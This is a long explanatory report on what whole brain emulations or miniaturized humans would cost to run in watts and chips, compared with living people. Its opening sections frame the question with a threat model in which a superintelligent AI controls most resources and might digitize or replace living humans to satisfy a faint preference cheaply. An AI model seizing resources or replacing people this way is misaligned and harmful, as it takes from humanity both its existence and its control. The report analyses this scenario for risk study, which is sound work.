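# What emulated or miniaturized humans would cost to run, compared with living people

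## The question and the quantities it turns on

An emulated human is a computer model that thinks and acts as a particular person would because it reproduces the workings of that person's brain. The technology is usually called whole brain emulation. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Anders Sandberg (2014) describes it as one-to-one modelling of the function of the entire brain, in which a machine scans the brain, software decodes its circuitry, and a computer runs the result with an adequate virtual or real body. Nobody is close to doing this for a person. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report that models of the worm *C. elegans* now reproduce basic behaviours and models of the fruit fly predict how some of its circuits respond, while simulations approaching human scale exist only as feasibility tests with simplified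 neurons. A miniaturized human is a person, biological or artificial, with a smaller body or brain than people have today, who therefore needs less food or power.

How many resources would an emulated or miniaturized human need, compared with a living person? This is a question about energy and engineering, and it matters mostly because of an argument about what a very capable AI might do with humanity.

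### Why the price would matter

Suppose that an AI far more capable than people controls most of the available energy and matter, and that it has a faint preference that humans exist. It also has many other uses for that energy and matter, so it has a reason to satisfy the preference with as little of them as it can. A preference's cheapest satisfier is the arrangement that meets its condition using the least energy and matter. If an emulated brain meets the condition, and running one takes less than keeping a person alive, then the cheapest satisfier contains no living people. The AI might keep the emulations and use the farmland that feeds people for something else.

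Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably end humanity, come close to this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant, for argument's sake, an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on free people getting what they want, and then describe ways it could interpret that preference. In one, the AI decides it can't spare much physical matter for humans, so it digitizes everyone's brain and leaves the copies to themselves in a simulated environment. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an example, not a prediction. They expect that no AI would start down this path, and that if one did, it would take some much weirder route.

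Another part of the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, explains the reasoning about cost more plainly by comparing people to hens. The executives of factory farms mainly wanted eggs. Hens were the only efficient source, so the farms kept hens, but in whatever conditions gave the most eggs for the money. Cows may fare worse than hens, because several companies are trying to make beef without them, and a civilization better at arranging atoms would have far fewer cows. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the comparison only to preferences for something that humans produce or exemplify, such as truth or symmetry. They treat an AI that cared directly about human welfare as a separate case. A bare preference that humans exist doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is about humans but need not be about how they fare or which ones they are.

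The argument that an AI would replace living people needs two premises. The first is that an emulation or a smaller person meets the condition in the AI's preference. The second is that this substitute takes fewer resources to sustain than a living person. If either premise is false, this argument fails, though other arguments for replacing living people could still hold.

Whether a substitute counts depends on what the AI prefers, and only indirectly on what survival or personal identity consist in. In the discussion below his essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares declines to count an "optimized" facsimile of humanity as a case in which the AI has spared us. Many people would agree with him, and the AI could agree too but build the facsimile anyway if that was all it wanted. In the comments on another of Soares's essays, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the AI alignment researcher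 Paul Christiano argues that people who care about cows do not just have a taste for cow-shaped objects that something better designed could satisfy; they care a little that actual cows get what those cows want. An AI that cared about existing people in this way could not swap them for something cheaper unless they agreed to it. Another participant in the same discussion expects instead that an AI's concern for something human-like would fix on an idealized human, in which case living people might be replaced even if they cost no more than the replacement.

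No figure in watts can settle that dispute. This report examines the second premise, which concerns quantities that people can estimate.

### Emulation, simulation and level of detail

The cost of a substitute depends first on whether it is a simulation or an emulation, a distinction Zanichelli and colleagues take from Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who drew it in 2008. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the brain's internal processes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those processes, down to some chosen level of detail.

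Their illustration is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, and it may do very well on subjects the diary covers. But a diary holds far less information than anyone would need to work out the state of the diarist's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will most likely produce a plausible invention, whereas an emulation of the diarist would recall the memory or report that there was none.

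The distinction matters to the cheapest-satisfier argument because the two kinds of model differ enormously in price. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo that a contributor to the forum LessWrong wrote with the help of a language model, estimates that the chips needed for one detailed emulation could instead serve between 1,250 and 2,500 simultaneous copies of a leading AI model. How much the AI would save therefore depends on whether a chatbot with a human persona would satisfy it or only the diarist would, and with the diarist it might save nothing. Here, "simplified human" means any stand-in with less detail than a faithful emulation, from a pared-down brain model to that chatbot.

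Level of detail means the finest parts of the brain that a model represents. In the coarsest models, each neuron is a simple unit with an activity level and no electrical spikes. A point neuron has no shape, but it adds up its inputs and fires a spike when they pass a threshold. A compartmental neuron has several sections, each with its own voltage and membrane currents, so the model can capture activity along the neuron's branches. Still finer models represent individual molecules. By the memo's figures, moving from point neurons to compartmental neurons multiplies the computing required by roughly 100.

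Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" as a model with a complete and accurate wiring diagram, diverse cell types, compartmental neurons, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signalling systems, and time steps of microseconds or less. A model could meet this minimum without closely resembling the original brain, so resemblance has to be measured separately. No one yet knows which biological details a close resemblance requires, which accounts for much of the uncertainty about cost.

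### Units

This report compares emulated, miniaturized and living people by the power they use, measured in watts (W), or joules per second. An adult who eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in 8.4 million joules over 86,400 seconds, or 97 W, so 100 W is the usual round figure for a whole human body. The brain uses about 20 W of that. An emulation stands in for the whole person, not just the brain, so a fair comparison starts from 100 W. Counting the energy used to grow the food would raise the figure for a living person, because the fields take in far more energy as sunlight than the food contains.

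Energy is a less familiar measure of cost than dollars, but it suits this problem better. Today's prices for chips and labour reflect today's markets. An AI that ran its own mines and factories would not rent computers by the hour, but it would still need energy.

Computing speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Energy efficiency is the number of operations a machine performs per joule (FLOP/J). A chip that performs 10^14 operations per second while drawing 100 W has an efficiency of 10^12 FLOP/J.

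Most of the quantities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The memo puts a detailed real-time emulation at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s before any savings, and also cites a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the computing needed to match what the brain accomplishes. These figures differ by a factor of 14,000, so a factor of two in somebody's diet makes little difference to the comparison.

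### The formula

Divide operations per second by operations per joule and the operations cancel, leaving joules per second, which is power. So:

*power of an emulation = operations per second ÷ operations per joule, plus the power for memory, communication and cooling*

*cost gap = upkeep of a living person ÷ power of the emulation*

Upkeep here means the continuous power needed to keep one person going. Land and matter are also part of upkeep, but they need to be counted separately unless someone converts them into watts, for example by counting the sunlight that falls on the land. A cost gap above 1 means the substitute needs less upkeep than the living person, and a gap below 1 means it needs more.

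The extra terms in the first line can outweigh the arithmetic. For mammal-sized brains, Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw processing power. They estimate that a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single Blackwell Ultra, an Nvidia graphics chip, can supply. But it also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the chip has 0.288 terabytes, so running it would require buying and powering four to seven chips for their memory, even though one could do the computation.

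"Operations per second" means per second of the emulated person's life, which may not match a second on the clock. A 2024 simulation mentioned in the memo ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips at about 1/120 of natural speed, so its real-time factor, the seconds of computer time needed for one second of brain activity, was about 120. The energy such a machine uses per second of simulated life is its power multiplied by 120 seconds.

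A toy example shows how the quantities combine, using numbers chosen for easy division rather than as estimates. If a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s and the hardware delivers 10^13 FLOP/J, the arithmetic takes 100 W. If memory, communication and cooling take another 100 W, the emulation draws 200 W. A living person at 100 W uses half as much power, so the cost gap is 0.5. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

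| Toy case | FLOP/s | FLOP/J | Arithmetic | Memory, communication, cooling | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10^15 | 10^13 | 100 W | 100 W | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic 100 times as efficient | 10^15 | 10^15 | 1 W | 100 W | about 1 |
| Everything 100 times as efficient | 10^15 | 10^15 | 1 W | 1 W | 50 |
| 1,000 times as much computing, old hardware | 10^18 | 10^13 | 100,000 W | 100,000 W | 0.0005 |

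In the second row, a hundredfold improvement in arithmetic barely brings the emulation level with the person, because memory and the rest still draw 100 W. The figure for the living person can change by just as much. Counting 10,000 W for upkeep instead of 100 W, to cover growing food and everything else a body needs, raises the ratio in the starting case from 0.5 to 50.

The formula leaves out the one-off cost of making the substitute. The memo puts the cost of scanning one human brain at perhaps $4 billion with an optimized set-up of present-day microscopes. If the emulation runs for a million years, that comes to $4,000 a year.

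How much the AI gains from a larger cost gap also depends on whether it wants a fixed number of humans or has a fixed budget. If it wants a fixed number, a tenfold gap saves 90 percent of their upkeep and a 1,000-fold gap saves 99.9 percent, so nearly all of the saving comes from the first factor of 10. If it has a fixed budget and wants as many humans as possible, a 1,000-fold gap lets it support 100 times as many as a tenfold gap.

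### Three views of the gap

One view is that simulated humans would be far cheaper to run than living ones, because a mind on a computer needs no crops or body heat and mature hardware could run it on very little power. A second view is that a faithful emulation would cost more than the person it copies. The memo estimates that one emulation on rented chips would cost about $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior knowledge worker. A third view is that the difference is too small to matter. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing humans would give an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference about humans would outweigh the gain.

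The memo and the people who expect simulated humans to be cheap can both be right, because they consider different cases. Those people usually assume hardware that does not exist yet, and often a less detailed simulation, while the memo estimates the cost of running compartmental neurons on chips that anyone can rent today. Their estimates differ in operations per second and operations per joule. Christiano's guess depends on neither, because he compares the cost of sparing humans with everything else the AI could own.

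## The case that simulated humans would be far cheaper

Factory farms keep hens because hens are the cheapest source of eggs. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, farmers have also bred hens that lay faster, and meat chickens whose breasts grow so large that some of the birds can't walk. A farmer who cares only about the product looks for savings in the animal's body as well as its housing.

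Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that loves a peculiar kind of symmetry that humans show unusually well. Such an AI might keep humans, but it would get more of what it wanted from clones of the most symmetrical person alive, or from engineered improvements, than from the present population. Letting them roam free is "not the cheapest way to keep them alive and symmetrical", so it would probably store them compactly and use the space for more of them. An AI that wanted only for humans to exist could also choose which humans existed, in what bodies and in what conditions. If a computer can hold a human mind with fewer resources than a body needs, digitizing everyone would save the most resources.

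Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* gives examples of how an AI might care a little about people. In one, the AI digitizes everyone. In others, it leaves people their bodies, for instance by building them a small habitable world. The book doesn't estimate how much matter digitizing would save, and the farming comparison doesn't provide an estimate either. Ranchers still keep cows because nobody can yet make beef easily without them. Similarly, an AI that considered only resource use would keep human bodies until computers could run a human mind with fewer resources.

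### What an emulated worker costs to run

The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), describes an economy in which emulated people, whom he calls ems, do most of the work. An em's main living expense is its computer. Hanson expects ems to spend about as much on renting hardware as on the energy and cooling to run it. He also expects ems on reversible hardware to use much less energy than human brains do at the same speed. Reversible hardware can undo its intermediate steps instead of erasing them. Since erasing a bit must release heat, a machine that erases very little can run on very little power.

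As a rough illustration, if an em used as much power as a brain, 20 W including cooling, and its hardware rent equaled the price of another 20 W, its upkeep would cost as much as 40 W of power. A living body uses 100 W, not counting the energy used to grow its food, so a person would cost 2.5 times as much to run. If "much less energy" meant a hundredth of what a brain uses, and hardware rent still equaled the cost of power, a person would cost 250 times as much. An em could therefore be cheaper than a person without being more efficient than a brain, because most of a person's power goes to the rest of the body. But its efficiency would have to be close to a brain's, and Hanson gets the large gap only by assuming hardware that nobody can buy today.

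In Hanson's economy, an employer choosing between a person and an em faces the AI's problem on a small scale. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a world with cheap human substitutes, light regulation and secure property, in which human labour earns about what the substitutes cost. That may be less than a human needs to live on.

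Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect the computer that runs a digital mind to become much cheaper than keeping a person's brain and body alive. They think the advantage continues above bare subsistence, because housing and transport for a body tend to cost more than their virtual equivalents, and a digital mind doesn't suffer from bad weather, pollution, disease or ageing. They ask what fairness would require if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. In that case, a human would use 120 times as much energy as a digital mind over the same period.

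The figure of 120 is hypothetical, and Shulman and Bostrom don't derive it from anything. In *Questions about and Objections to* *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2022), David Mathers complains that they call cheaper digital subsistence "plausible" without giving much argument for it. He is mostly right. Their main evidence is that computing has become enormously cheaper, which is a good reason to expect the cost of running a digital mind to fall. But whether it will fall below the cost of keeping a person alive also depends on how much computing a mind takes, which they don't estimate.

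### Where the savings would come from

An emulation runs on electricity from a solar panel or a reactor, whereas a living person depends on crops, which store only a small part of the sunlight that reaches them. This saving does not depend on how good the computer is. In the toy example above, counting everything a body needs made the gap a hundred times larger without any change to the emulation. But a comparison that counts the sunlight falling on crops should also count the sunlight falling on the solar panel. A panel that converts a fifth of the light into electricity needs 500 W of sunlight to deliver 100 W.

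Living bodies also need breathable air, liquid water and a narrow range of temperatures, while a computer running emulations needs power, materials and a way to get rid of heat. Yudkowsky and Soares picture the digitized humans in a "lonely clump of computers floating in space". The saving per person depends on how many people there are. The Earth's atmosphere serves eight billion people, so each person's share of the cost of keeping it is small. If an AI kept only a thousand living people, each would account for a thousandth of the cost of an entire habitat.

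Copying mainly reduces the cost of creating people. Shulman and Bostrom note that anyone with spare hardware can duplicate a digital mind immediately, whereas a human baby takes nine months to produce and then needs years of care. Copying also spreads the cost of scanning. If one scan costs $4 billion, the figure suggested in the memo cited earlier, and the AI makes a million copies, each copy's share is $4,000. Running a million copies still takes about a million times the power of running one, at least once their lives diverge. Making a million copies of one person also doesn't help an AI that wants the people now alive to go on existing.

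Pausing can cut the running cost, but how much depends on memory. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains Hanson's reasoning that an em running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but about the same amount of memory, because it has the same brain to store. As an invented example, a mind might draw 100 W for computing at normal speed and another 100 W to hold its memory. At a thousandth of normal speed, it would draw 100.1 W, just over half as much as before, but each second it experiences would take 100,100 joules instead of 200. At a thousand times normal speed, it would draw 100,100 W, but each experienced second would take only 100.1 joules.

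An AI that wanted as much human life as possible from its energy would therefore run its emulations fast. This works as long as computing cost stays roughly proportional to speed, which Hanson expects up to speeds well above the human one. An AI that wanted only that humans exist at every moment might instead stop its emulations and store their states on a medium that holds data without power, which would use almost no energy. Hanson thinks that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five minutes of experienced time, which suggests that he expects storage to be cheap compared with running. Whether a person in storage counts as existing would also depend on the AI's preference.

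The last saving comes from sharing hardware. Living people can't share a brain, but three ems that each pause for a third of the day could share two machines. Shulman and Bostrom describe a harsher version, in which economic pressure leads operators to erase "obsolete" minds as soon as newer ones would earn more on the same computers.

Copies of one person might also share stored data. If an emulation needs several chips for their memory, as in the mouse example above, most of the chips' processing capacity sits idle. Several copies that read the same stored wiring diagram could use some of that capacity. Companies already serve language models in a similar way, using one stored set of weights to answer many users at once. But people learn, and learning changes the brain's connections. The more faithfully the emulations reproduce those changes, the less data the copies will be able to share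 after a few years.

### The cost of virtual surroundings

An emulated person needs a virtual world to live in, and if that world took far more computation than the mind, most of the savings described so far would disappear. The best-known argument that it wouldn't take that much comes from Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). Bostrom argues there that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations like ours survive to acquire enormous computing power, almost none of the survivors run many simulations of their ancestors, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation. To show that a surviving civilization could run many of these simulations, he had to estimate how much computation one would take.

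Bostrom calls the people in these worlds simulated, but they are emulations by the definitions used here, because in his account the computer reproduces the brain's structure down to about the level of the synapse. He gives two estimates of the computing power needed for one brain. The first, about 10^14 operations per second, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who scaled up from the computing needed to reproduce the function of a piece of the retina. The second, 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second, is based on the number of synapses in the brain and how often they fire.

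Bostrom estimates that simulating all of human history would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. He multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each mind. The product is about 15 times larger than he reports, 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, but the error doesn't affect his argument. He cites a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second. Such a machine could run every human life so far in at most about 15 millionths of a second. It could run 10^25 people at once even if each mind took 10^17 operations per second, which is about a million billion times the present population.

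None of these totals includes the world around the people. Bostrom leaves it out because he thinks that simulating the brains takes most of the computation. The simulated world only has to be detailed enough that the people in it notice nothing wrong. The computer can omit the fine structure of the Earth's interior, where nobody goes, and store distant stars in highly compressed form. It may have to keep track of ordinary objects in inhabited places continuously, but it can fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom compares this to computer games, which typically draw only what a player can see and may generate new terrain as the player reaches it. Unlike a game designer, the operator of a simulation can also read the inhabitants' brains to predict where they are about to look.

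*Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) gives the cost of surroundings its own symbol, *C*_Env. It is the computing needed for a person's environment divided by the computing needed for the person's consciousness, averaged over people. For a fixed amount of computing, the number of people a simulator can run is then proportional to

*1 ÷ (1 + C_Env)*

If *C*_Env is 0.01, the surroundings add one percent to the cost of each person, while a value of 9 makes each person ten times as expensive. The value depends on what the inhabitants do, since the simulator must compute more for people who study microscopic physics than for people who ignore it.

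Bostrom considers the computation needed to simulate all sensory events negligible beside that needed for the cortex, because human senses take in at most about 10^8 bits per second. But this figure measures only the signal, and the computer also has to work out what the signal should be. A convincing view of a forest, for example, requires some model of the forest. Even so, the surroundings would need as much computation as the brain only if the computer used a million operations for every bit that reaches the senses, assuming the brain needs 10^14 operations per second, or a billion if it needs 10^17. People in the same room can also share one model of the room. The gap is smaller if the AI simulates a simplified human. If a mind needed only 10^10 operations per second, its surroundings would need as much computation at just 100 operations per bit.

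Two things could push the cost up. The first is computers inside the simulation. Bostrom says the simulator would need to represent them down to individual logic elements, because their users can check the results. He concedes that simulating our machines might eventually take more computing power than simulating our nervous systems, though he suggests in the FAQ that simulators could stop their inhabitants from using too much. The second is the need for other people. An AI that kept a single emulated person in a populated world would have to produce the neighbours somehow. They could be "shadow-people", simulated only well enough to convince the real inhabitant, but Bostrom says it isn't clear how much less computing power these would need than real people.

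### Simulating the whole Earth

Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, reaches a very different answer in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025). Starting from the principle that information is physical, he calculates the most information that a region of a given size and energy can contain, then the minimum energy a simulator would need to handle each bit. He assumes a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, that of the faint radiation that fills space, which keeps the energy requirement as low as he thinks reasonable.

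| What the computer reproduces | Finest scale | Bits | Energy to encode them once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10^-35 m | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^101 J |
| The Earth in full | 1.6 × 10^-35 m | 9.8 × 10^74 | about 3 × 10^52 J |
| The Earth at reduced resolution | 1.2 × 10^-23 m | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^28 J |

The simulation in the first row needs far more energy than the visible universe contains. The second needs about as much as it would take to pull the Milky Way apart, and roughly that much again at every time step. The third seems feasible at first, since it needs 4.3 × 10^28 joules, which the Sun gives off in about two minutes. Vazza bases the third simulation's scale on neutrinos, particles that can pass straight through the Earth. The most energetic neutrino detected so far has a wavelength of about 1.2 × 10^-23 metres, so he reasons that a coarser simulation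 would conflict with physicists' measurements.

The third case would run very slowly, because following such a neutrino requires time steps of about 4 × 10^-32 seconds, or more than 10^31 updates of every bit for each simulated second. Vazza calculates that a tiny black hole, the fastest computer that physics might allow, would need between 4.2 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^15 seconds, or roughly 1.3 million to 100 million years, to simulate one second of life on Earth. (He gives the lower figure as 14 million years, apparently a conversion error.) Running in real time would take at least 10^66 W. With a time step of 10^-20 seconds, about the shortest interval that anyone has measured directly, it would still take 10^37 to 10^40 W, comparable at the upper end to a bright quasar.

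The two estimates differ because Vazza assumes the computer tracks the entire planet, down to the wavelength of the most energetic neutrino yet detected, whether or not anyone is observing it, while Bostrom assumes it tracks brains and fills in the rest on demand. At one operation per bit per step, Vazza's reduced Earth needs about 4 × 10^82 operations for each simulated second. Eight billion brains need 8 × 10^26 at Bostrom's highest figure. The difference is more than 55 orders of magnitude, which is too large to come from disagreement about brains or computers.

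Bostrom replies in the FAQ that critiques like Vazza's, which assume a fully comprehensive simulation, "miss the point". Edge and Brown (2026) responded in *Frontiers in Physics*, the journal that published Vazza's paper, and explain their objection in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They argue that a simulator has to produce coherent experiences and can do so without computing the physics that would normally underlie them. They also cite research by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister suggesting that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second, which would let a simulator render a great deal roughly.

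Vazza grants that simulating one reader's brain activity, and making up everything else, poses no obvious problem for computing. He objects that several people would need to share a consistent world, and that once they do physics experiments, keeping it consistent quickly requires a detailed model of the planet. Edge and Brown answer that he asserts this last step without arguing for it, and they seem to be right about that. For two physicists' readings to agree, the computer needs a record of what each detector showed and rules for what it should show next, but it doesn't need to follow every neutrino through the Earth's core. In April 2026 Vazza wrote on Mastodon that he stood by his view.

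Even Bostrom's standard may be stricter than necessary for an AI that wants humans to exist with as few resources as possible. His simulators want to deceive the people inside, or at least keep them from noticing anything odd. This AI could tell its emulations that they are in a simulation, give them a world no more detailed than a video game, and forbid particle physics experiments. It could also connect them to cameras and instruments outside, so that they could observe the real universe, including its neutrinos, without the AI having to simulate it. Unless the AI's preference covers the quality of their surroundings, most of the computation will go to running their minds.

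### Modest detail and efficient computers

Everyone who expects simulated humans to be far cheaper relies on the two remaining assumptions, that a mind needs only modest detail and that computers will become very efficient. Bostrom's operation counts show how many minds a huge computer could run, but he doesn't say how much power those operations would take, so the counts alone can't show that a mind on a computer costs less than a person. The next table gives the efficiency a computer would need for arithmetic alone, leaving out memory, communication and cooling. It treats Bostrom's operations as equivalent to FLOP, and its last row uses the memo's figure for compartmental neurons.

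| Computing for one mind | To match a 100 W person | For a cost gap of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^12 FLOP/J | 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/J |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/J | 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/J |
| 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/J | 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP/J |

Bostrom gives a reason to think the upper rows are closer to the truth. Neurons are noisy and unreliable, so he thinks the brain probably contains a lot of small-scale redundancy that a computer with dependable parts could leave out. But he also allows that a simulation might need more than 10^17 operations per second if it had to reproduce the internal workings of synapses and of the branches through which neurons receive signals. Compartmental neurons include those branches. If a faithful copy of a person needs compartmental neurons and no shortcut is found, a computer must be 140,000 times as efficient as the first row requires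 just to match the person it replaces.

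## The case that a faithful emulation would cost more than a living person

The figure of 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second comes from the LessWrong memo on whole brain emulation, which also calculates how many chips one emulated person would need. Its author, who posts as djbinder, is almost certainly Damon Binder. The djbinder profile on the Effective Altruism Forum lists a physics PhD, a period at the Future of Humanity Institute and a job researching biosecurity at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Those details match Binder's staff page at Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called.

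Binder asks whether emulated people could help humanity through the arrival of very capable AI, for instance by letting trusted experts work as many fast copies. He concludes that emulations would probably come too late and cost too much. He sets the longer term aside, so his figures aren't a forecast of what mature technology would cost. He says that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed arithmetic. The arithmetic is simple enough to check, and most of it holds up.

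### Counting the chips

Binder starts from a model in the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues that gives each neuron five compartments and updates the whole brain 10,000 times a second. Each neuron takes about 345 operations per update, so the brain's 86 billion neurons need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Its 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, take only about 8 operations each per update, but together they need nearly 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 98 percent of the total.

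He then supposes that the emulation runs on the H100, a graphics chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The H100's fastest circuits multiply dense grids of numbers, and the emulation can't use them because the brain's connections are too sparse and irregular. The chip's ordinary circuits perform 67 trillion operations per second. Dividing 1.4 × 10^19 by 6.7 × 10^13 gives about 209,000 chips.

The chips also have to read the synapses' data from memory. At 16 bytes per synapse, the data totals 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes), and reading it 10,000 times a second means moving 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second. One H100 can read about 3 × 10^12 bytes per second, so the reading alone would take 9 million chips. Some data can stay close to the circuits that use it, and Binder assumes this cuts the number of chips tenfold, to 900,000. He gives a range of 400,000 to a million but doesn't explain the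 lower end.

Almost all of this work is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second and no spike reaches a given synapse at well over 99 percent of updates. A program can instead ignore each synapse until a spike arrives, then calculate in one step how far its state has decayed since the last one. That takes about 100 operations, so at one spike per second a synapse needs 100 operations per second instead of 80,000, an 800-fold reduction.

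The saving for the whole simulation is much smaller, at most about 44-fold, because simulating the neurons still takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s whether or not any spikes arrive. Each spike also goes to about 2,000 synapses scattered across memory, a pattern that graphics chips handle badly, and many spikes have to travel between machines. Binder estimates the overall saving at between 10-fold and 50-fold. Nobody has published a test near this scale.

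He also doubles the computing and memory to allow for long-term learning, which the original model leaves out. He then offsets part of the increase by storing numbers less precisely. His central estimate is 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which he says about 5,000 chips could supply. He appears to count the benefit of lower precision twice, and the correct number is nearer 9,000 chips.

The mistake makes no difference, because memory now sets the number of chips. The machine has to store the state of every synapse, however rarely it is updated. After the savings from lower precision, Binder needs to store 3.5 petabytes. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that takes about 44,000 chips, which he rounds to 40,000 and treats as the pessimistic end of his range.

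His central estimate of 20,000 chips and his optimistic estimate of 10,000 both depend on deleting the weakest synapses to shrink the data to 2 petabytes and 1 petabyte, respectively. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves properly after such a cut, so even the central estimate is somewhat optimistic. Without the cut, the 3 to 5 petabytes he gives for the synapses would fill roughly 37,000 to 62,000 chips.

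### Price and speed

An H100 rents for about $2 an hour, so 20,000 of them cost about $40,000 an hour. Binder's full range is $20,000 to $80,000. At $40,000 an hour, an emulation running at natural speed would cost 200 times the $200 an hour that he allows for a senior knowledge worker. If it ran five times faster, each hour of its experience would cost $8,000, or 40 times as much as an hour of the worker's time.

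He puts this machine's limit at five times natural speed. Every chip must finish one update before any can start the next, and each update covers 100 microseconds of the emulated person's life. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times natural speed, it has 20 microseconds per update, which leaves some time for synapses and communication. At ten times, it has only 10 microseconds, too few even for the neurons. Beyond a hundred times, an update would have to finish in less time than a single message takes to cross the network, so adding chips wouldn't help.

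Even five times natural speed looks optimistic on Binder's own numbers. With one spike per second at each synapse, the chips must move about 1.1 × 10^16 bytes per second at natural speed. At five times that speed, and after the deletions in his central case, each chip would need to move about 1.6 × 10^12 bytes per second, roughly half of its maximum. Binder expects the chips to reach only 10 to 30 percent of that maximum when reading scattered data, which would limit the emulation to between one and three times natural speed.

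A wage is also the wrong comparison if the AI only wants humans to exist, because a knowledge worker earns far more than food and shelter cost. A person living on $20 a day costs 83 cents an hour, and the emulation running at natural speed costs about 48,000 times as much. Binder also compares emulations with AI systems that do the same work, and argues that emulations will probably never compete with them. That wouldn't deter an AI that wanted humans rather than work, and Binder himself says that any case for emulations has to rest on something that specifically requires a human.

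### Power

Binder gives no figure for power, but it can be estimated from the number of chips. An H100 draws up to about 700 W, so 20,000 of them draw up to about 14 megawatts (MW) before cooling. At that level, one emulated person uses as much power as 700,000 living brains or 140,000 living bodies. The cost gap, measured as a body's power divided by the emulation's, is about 0.000007.

| Binder's case | Data to hold | Chips | Rent per hour | Power at 700 W per chip | Living bodies on the same power |
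|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | 28 MW | 280,000 |
| Central | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | 14 MW | 140,000 |
| Optimistic | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | 7 MW | 70,000 |

The emulation would still use about 47 times as much energy per second of life as a living person if three assumptions were changed in its favour. Chips that spend most of their time holding data may draw much less than 700 W, so the first assumption is that they draw a tenth of that. The second is that a living person's upkeep is the 10,000 W used earlier instead of 100 W, and the third is that the emulation experiences three seconds for every second of clock time.

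At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 14 MW of electricity costs $1,400 an hour, less than 4 percent of the $40,000 rent. The rest covers chips, buildings, staff and profit, which is another reason to compare watts rather than dollars.

No existing industry could supply what emulating a whole population would require. Binder uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough to emulate 2,000 people if the chips did nothing else. Emulating all eight billion people now alive would take 1.1 × 10^17 W, about two-thirds of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, whereas their bodies use 8 × 10^11 W from food.

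### Scanning a brain

An AI that wants humans to exist already has living ones, but to get an emulated one it must first scan a brain in enough detail to pick out individual synapses. Electron microscopes can do this, but Binder estimates that one microscope would take 80 years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, and he estimates that scanning one would cost about $100 billion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, gives the same budget for a human brain. It also shows the cost of mapping one neuron's connections falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030.

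Binder's lower figure of $4 billion relies on expansion microscopy, which uses a gel to swell tissue to 16 to 24 times its original width so that synapses are visible under cheaper light microscopes. One of the microscopes used for this so far would need about 900,000 years to scan a human brain. Other light microscopes collect images 56 times faster but don't yet capture enough detail. If engineers solved that problem, 16,000 of these faster microscopes, at up to $250,000 each, could scan a brain in a year. The $4 billion figure is optimistic because it works out to about 5 cents per neuron, a twentieth of the price that the 2025 summary shows for 2030.

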